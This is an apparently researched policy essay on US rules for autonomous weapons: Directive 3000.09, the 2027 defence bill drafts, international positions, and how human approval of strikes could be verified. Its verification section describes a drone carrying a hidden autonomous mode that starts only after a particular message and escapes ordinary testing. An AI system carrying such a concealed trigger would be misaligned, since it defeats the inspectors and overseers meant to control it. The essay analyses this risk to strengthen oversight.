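The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase doesn't require manual control. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the words "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. They don't appear in the 2023 directive either.

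The directive does distinguish between approving a target and approving an area. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it is autonomous, even if an operator can stop it. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The table applies these definitions to the mission in the valley and to two other cases.

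| What the system does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks five vehicles that an operator has picked out | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Attacks any armoured vehicle it finds in the valley | Autonomous | Yes |
| Intercepts drones in a mass attack on a staffed base, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Follows an intruder with unarmed drones, as in Guarded Swarms | Outside the directive | No |

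This gives the manager of an American weapons programme a practical reason to let a person choose the targets, because that avoids the senior review. But if an operator can switch off the approval gate and let the software choose, the weapon has an autonomous mode and needs the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the requirement for human judgment.

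The exemption for saturation attacks covers only weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or mass attacks, and that select only equipment, not people, as targets. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations, so a swarm could have an automatic defence against enemy drones without a senior review. The rules on testing, cybersecurity and legal review still apply in both cases.

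An operator must also be able to stop these weapons before they do unacceptable damage. An American interceptor that worked as Ukraine's Octopus reportedly does would qualify if someone could stop it. The directive sets no minimum time that the operator must be given to do so. If 100 drones arrived in five minutes, a lone supervisor would have an average of three seconds to decide whether to stop each interception.

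### Interference and lost links

The Department of Defense is much more specific about interference than about approval. Designers must protect weapons against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that an unintended strike or an unauthorised party could cause. Testers must check that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries", and AI components must withstand spoofing. The department's directive defines failure to include jamming, decoys, infiltration of the supply chain, human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. If a decoy fools an approver, that therefore counts as a failure that the designers should have made less likely.

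However, the directive sets no measurable standard for operators who approve requests. It requires clear displays and training, but it doesn't limit how many requests one operator may handle or specify what share of false requests an operator should catch. It also doesn't explicitly link human judgment to security. A programme could meet the cybersecurity rules by protecting its approval messages well and still rely on an operator who approves every request.

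The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact, for example through jamming, it select only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. The 2023 version has no separate clause on this, but its definitions have much the same effect, because a weapon that starts choosing targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode and so needs the senior review. Neither version forbids such a weapon outright, and officials who approved one would be accepting that an enemy could trigger the autonomous mode with a jammer.

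The 2023 text requires a weapon to keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't ask, so it would have to end the attack if it couldn't keep to those limits.

### The update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Basumallik and colleagues report that the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

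The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly aims to speed up the use of AI. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action. Supervision would satisfy that definition even if nobody approved anything in advance.

The memorandum is stricter about attempts to stop a system from working. The government must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier would probably break this rule if it built in its own approval requirement that the government couldn't remove.

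Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week later, concerned that a quick revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' attempts to cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies would withdraw permission to use their bases and airspace (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). An enemy with this aim would not care which civilians or allied soldiers the swarm hit, so this deception is easier than steering the swarm towards a particular target.

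The memorandum also calls for an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Regular reviews could help the rules keep up with new forms of attack, but they also give each administration a yearly opportunity to weaken the rules.

Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions instead. The wider definition has a security advantage, because an enemy can corrupt a target list long before it reaches a drone. If an operator then approved each target on the list, the weapon would meet the definition of semi-autonomous, even though the important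 mistake had already happened.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could put the requirements into law, which a defence secretary could not simply rewrite. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explains what it involves:

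- Human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end its operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must make manual control possible.
- The people in control must receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would also write the existing senior review into law, require testing against adaptive adversaries, and set up a central record of failures and near misses. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

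Most of these provisions describe a human on the loop rather than in the loop, but they would still help with security. Reports of a near miss caused by a decoy could warn other units, and records of how the software chose a target could help investigators distinguish an operator's mistake from tampering. A fail-safe that hands control to a person is of little use when jamming has cut that person off, so its value depends on what the drone does after losing contact.

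One provision would reserve a particular decision for people by banning the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore comply by personally making the launch decision on the basis of a target list or warning that software had produced.

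The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, a phrase associated with Senator Mark Kelly's amendment. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the amendment would effectively override the president's order by preventing people from being removed from the sequence that leads to a strike. That claim seems too strong, because a commander can be responsible for everything a swarm does in an area without having approved any of its targets. Responsibility may make commanders more careful, but it doesn't stop a swarm from acting on a forged command.

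The House Armed Services Committee approved its own, less detailed version by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reports. That version instructs the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 itself and consider many of the same issues, according to the Arms Control Association. It would go further than the current directive by requiring the revision to cover mission planning, where software may propose targets days before a strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

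The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 to send its bill to the full Senate, and on 15 June it became *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. At that date, no member had introduced it in the House, and it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

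The first two parts of the December text, on procurement and research, list standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, but no general rule on human judgment. The Senate's rules may still appear later in the text, because the Senate committee had placed them in a much later part of its bill, among the provisions on cyber operations and AI. Until Congress enacts a text that contains the Senate's rules, they are best treated as proposals.

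Earlier defence acts give Congress some oversight. Basumallik and colleagues describe a requirement for annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must also notify the defence committees within 30 days if it waives the senior review. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. If a war lasted only a few weeks, Congress might learn of a waiver after the fighting had ended.

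### Geneva and the national positions

International law doesn't require a person to approve each strike either. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not military. A planner who approves an area can meet the duty to verify in some circumstances, such as at sea. The duty to cancel is harder to meet when nobody can contact the drones.

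On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reports that the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules. For now, the decision places no new obligation on anyone who operates a swarm.

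Britain has used firmer language about human involvement than the United States, but it doesn't require approval for each strike. In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits in advance. A British swarm could therefore meet the policy if a person approved its area of attack before take-off, while an American swarm would need a senior review for the same arrangement. Ukraine's reported ban on fully autonomous targeting of people comes closer to requiring approval for each strike, although accounts of its scope differ.

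### Should a treaty require approval?

Campaigners argue that voluntary policies are too easy to change or avoid. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for limited use of waivers, transparent reviews, national laws and a new treaty. They noted that Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations. The president's order in June strengthened their argument by showing that a government can demand a new version of its own policy within three months.

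Opponents of a fixed approval rule also have practical reasons, since mass attacks and jamming can both defeat a system that has to wait for human approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A treaty would restrain only the states that obey it, and their enemies would know that those states' swarms had to wait for approval.

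These objections are strongest against a single rule for every use of force, and not all supporters of a treaty want such a rule. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets and on the duration, area and scale of use. The American exemption for defence against materiel shows that a rule can treat an incoming drone differently from a person.

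A treaty could let supervised software intercept uncrewed weapons, and let a drone that loses its link finish an approved attack, while requiring a person to approve each attack on people. This would answer much of the objection about speed and jamming. The remaining dispute would be over attacks on people and moving vehicles beyond the reach of reliable communications, where an approval rule would force an army to use another weapon or let the target go. For attacks on people, that disadvantage seems worth accepting, because otherwise an enemy could remove the need for approval by jamming the link.

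An approval rule alone would do little for security. A state could comply with it while giving the approver two seconds to answer over an unprotected link. For the rule to protect civilians from a hijacked or deceived swarm as well as from the swarm's owner, negotiators would need to add requirements for authentication, what happens when the link fails, and the time and evidence approvers receive.

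### Checking a rule that exists in software

Two drones can look identical even though one requires approval for each target and the other doesn't. An inspector can find a hidden missile, but searching a drone may not reveal a setting that its owner can change in seconds. Verification therefore has to cover the software, how people use it and any changes after the inspection.

Inspectors could test the behaviour directly by cutting the link and seeing whether the drone attacks. If it did not attack in 59 independent tests, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would attack less than 5 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Such tests are useful for finding faults, but no number of ordinary tests would reveal a hidden mode that an owner had added to start only after a particular message.

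Inspectors could also read the code and record its cryptographic fingerprint, a short value that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, a matching fingerprint would show that the approved version was still installed, provided the inspectors could trust the device that reported it. But engineers have to update the software often, for example to recognise trucks with new camouflage. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram weapons quickly. A fingerprint would show that an update had changed the program, but someone would still have to judge whether the change affected the approval gate.

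That judgment would be easier if the gate were separate from the rest of the software. Inspectors could examine a chip like the one Borghoff and colleagues propose and check that the weapon's firing circuit can't close without a valid approval. They wouldn't need to see the recognition software, which a state would want to hide because it reveals what might deceive the drone. They would also need to check that no wiring bypasses the chip. Even then, the chip couldn't distinguish a person's approval from that of a script like the one in the Guarded Swarms tests.

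Records can help to show whether people were making the decisions. Suppose each approval covers one target and up to four drones. If a unit used 200 attack drones but recorded only 45 approvals, those would cover at most 180 drones, and at least 20 would need an explanation. If one person approved 120 strikes in an hour, the average decision took no more than 30 seconds. Signing each record and linking it to the one before would make later changes easier to detect, but it wouldn't stop the owner from inventing approvals as the strikes happened, so inspectors would need to compare the records with duty rosters, radio logs and the number of munitions in storage.

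Within one country, an independent office can do much of this work under secrecy rules. In the United States, the Senate draft assigns a large part of it to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The public sees very little of the process. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews of particular weapons.

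Enemies are unlikely to show each other their code or approval records during a war, so investigators may have only the wreckage. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antenna for contacting an operator, which is good evidence that nobody could have approved its final target in flight. Finding an antenna in other wreckage would be much weaker evidence of compliance, because it would show only that the drone could have received an approval.
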